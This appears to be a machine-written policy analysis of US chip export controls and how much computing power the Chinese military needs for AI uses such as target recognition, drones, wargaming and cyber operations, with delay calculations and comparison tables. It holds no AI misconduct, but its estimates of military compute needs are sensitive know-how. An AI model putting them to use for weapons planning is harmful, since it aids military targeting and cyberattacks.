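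The most serious objection to denying computing power is that the PLA may already have models good enough for most of what it wants. A delay at DeepSeek does little harm to a unit that only wants translations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train (6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), equivalent to 950 H100s running for 100 days.

Cyber operations are an exception, and command may be another. Bresnick suggests that the PLA wants AI advice partly to make up for inexperienced officers, and such officers would benefit from a model with better judgment. It is unclear whether the newest models have better military judgment, because there are so few cases from war to test them on.

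Opponents of the controls also worry that shortages will push China to improve its own chip industry. Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, told SCMP that more bans would do this. Allen agrees that the controls made China want its own chips more, but thinks China would have pursued them anyway. China came to dominate solar cell manufacturing without any American controls on the equipment. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology.

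### A hypothesis about military AI

In the position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory call for countries to agree on limits to military AI and check each other's compliance. Limits on computing power could be part of such a deal, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do.

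Fujimoto and Benz hypothesize that computing power may track certain risks more closely in military AI than in general AI. They have no measurements to support this and call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning.

The existing results are mixed. Larger models hardly helped with radio signals, and a drone-racing policy eventually stopped improving with longer training, but Black and Darken's simulated commander was still improving when its training ended. One could test the hypothesis by training such commanders with increasing amounts of computing power, then measuring their skill in a more realistic simulator than the one they trained in.

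Even if the hypothesis were true, a treaty could cover only uses that need enough computing power for inspectors to notice, which would leave out most target-recognition systems. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can advance in small laboratories and computing clusters.

### How long a delay lasts

The computing needed for a given capability falls every year as methods improve, so a use that is out of reach today becomes affordable later. Consider a buyer with 1% of the computing power that a use now requires. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, the wait is

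years = log 100 / log g

One percent of Grok 4's training compute is 5×10^24 FLOP, or 1,450 H100s running for 100 days. The PLA's visible purchases would provide that much compute, so the calculation roughly describes the situation of a Chinese military that had to train a frontier-class model using only its own chips.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year on average, a rate at which a 100-fold fall takes 1.8 years. It fell 75-fold a year when a score had just been reached for the first time, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell 725-fold in under 18 months.

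Other measurements vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. It also cites an earlier result of only 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for a much faster rate for developers who follow others. A reader replied that a yearly fall of 16- to 26-fold was reasonable for the computing needed to reach a benchmark score, but overstated the progress in training methods.

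| What falls | Fall per year | Wait with 1% of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running, average (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Cost of running, two years after a score is first reached (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| Cost of running, AIME 2024 (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.2-fold | 3.9 years |
| Computing for training (Epoch AI) | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Computing for training, fastest estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

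A buyer who can't get new chips has to wait somewhat longer than an estimate based on running costs would indicate, because part of the fall in those costs comes from better hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. Over roughly nine years, that is a 1.5-fold improvement a year. Dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in running costs by 1.5 leaves an 8.7-fold fall, which lengthens the wait from 1.8 to 2.1 years. Epoch's sixfold figure for training doesn't need this correction, because it is already measured in computing instead of money.

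Prices can also fall for reasons that don't help a military. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the decline may be a subsidy from investors. Another reader expected the cost of completed work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer, since someone still has to check the results.

An older projection implies longer waits. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) projected that the cost of training a given capability would fall 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Better algorithms alone would cut it about 2.7-fold a year. At those rates, the wait is 3.3 years for a buyer with access to new chips and 4.6 years for one without. CNAS expected buyers restricted to older chips to pay about ten times as much for training by 2027 and to stay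 two to three years behind. That lag is consistent with the projected rate of algorithmic improvement, which would offset a tenfold cost penalty in 2.3 years.

These waits are for a capability that exists today, and the frontier will have moved by the time the buyer gets it. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Epoch estimates, that is equivalent to 30 times more computing each year. If the buyer's computing grows just as fast and stays at 1% of the leader's, the lag is log 100 / log 30 years, or 16 months. If the buyer's computing never grows, the lag increases every year. The buyer would wait 2.6 years to match today's best model, but a model released a year from now would take 3.5 years from its release to match.

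A Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's computing would lag by log 10 / log 30 years, or about eight months. In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind. Distillation and published research could explain the shorter lag, or the labs may have more than a tenth of the computing.

The controls cause only part of this lag. If Chinese labs would have three times as much computing without them, then the controls account for log 3 / log 30 of it, or about four months. The threefold figure is a guess, but even a tenfold increase would give only eight months. In cyber operations, four months could decide whether an attack works. For most other military purposes, such a delay would be small compared with the time it takes to buy a system and train people to use it.

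These numbers also fit a prediction by Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities. She said in December 2024 that new controls would not stop technologies due by 2027, the year by which American intelligence agencies believe Xi Jinping wants the PLA ready for an operation against Taiwan. The controls were probably aimed at capabilities for 2035, according to Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024).

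A delay of two or three years on today's models would end well before 2035, so the controls would have to delay each new generation too. If present trends continued until then, a force whose computing stayed fixed at 1% of today's frontier level would start 2035 with models like those at the frontier in late 2029. A force whose computing grew with the frontier, staying at 1% of it, would be only 16 months behind. Bresnick calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time, which is a fair description if the Pentagon uses that time.

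The wait calculation assumes that the buyer learns the methods that make training cheaper. CNAS noted in 2024 that some leading labs had begun to keep details of these methods secret. A buyer who has to rediscover them needs computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run, and so waits longer.

### The uses compared

The table gives the central or typical estimate for each use and lists separately the versions that need much more computing. Needs are in H100s in constant use unless noted. About 18,000 H100-equivalents made up 1% of the AI chips inside China at the end of 2025, so denying computing power can hardly affect a use that needs far fewer.

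| Use | Training need | Running need | Scarcest input | Plausible effect of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition | 31 | one small chip per weapon | images of the enemy's equipment | none |
| Detectors on satellite images and video | 100 for four months | 4–840 for all land daily; 310 for 10,000 video feeds | labelled images | none |
| Vision-language models on 10,000 video feeds | can use an open-weight model | 3,500; 850,000 at full detail | chips, at full detail | limits the most detailed version |
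| Drone lock-on and navigation | 9 | one cheap module per drone | combat footage, recent maps | none |
| Air combat and drone groups | 340 | one onboard computer per aircraft | accurate simulators | none, or a slight delay |
| Drones that replace human judgment | perhaps 67,000 | a computer of about 100 watts | footage of rare situations | delays |
| Electronic warfare | 180, mostly for physics | configurable chips | recordings of enemy signals | none |
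| Maintenance and supply | 1 | ordinary servers | accurate records | none |
| War planning by self-play | 5–23 for a year, plus 160,000 processor cores | small | a realistic simulator | none, or a slight delay |
| Wargames with language models, 10,000 campaigns a night | can use an open-weight model | 11,000–1.1 million | realistic opponents | limits |
| Reading a billion messages a day | six H100-days of fine-tuning | 94–8,800 | linguists and dialect text | none, or limits the most thorough version |
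| Agents for 2 million personnel | can use an open-weight model | 56,000–560,000 | chips in secure data centers | limits |
| Cyber operations with the best models | at least 29,000 for 100 days for a 10^26 FLOP run, plus experiments | 210–860 for 1,000 attempts a day | access to the newest models | delays |
| A military lab on OpenAI's scale | about 870,000 for research | hundreds of thousands | chips and researchers | delays, and could block |
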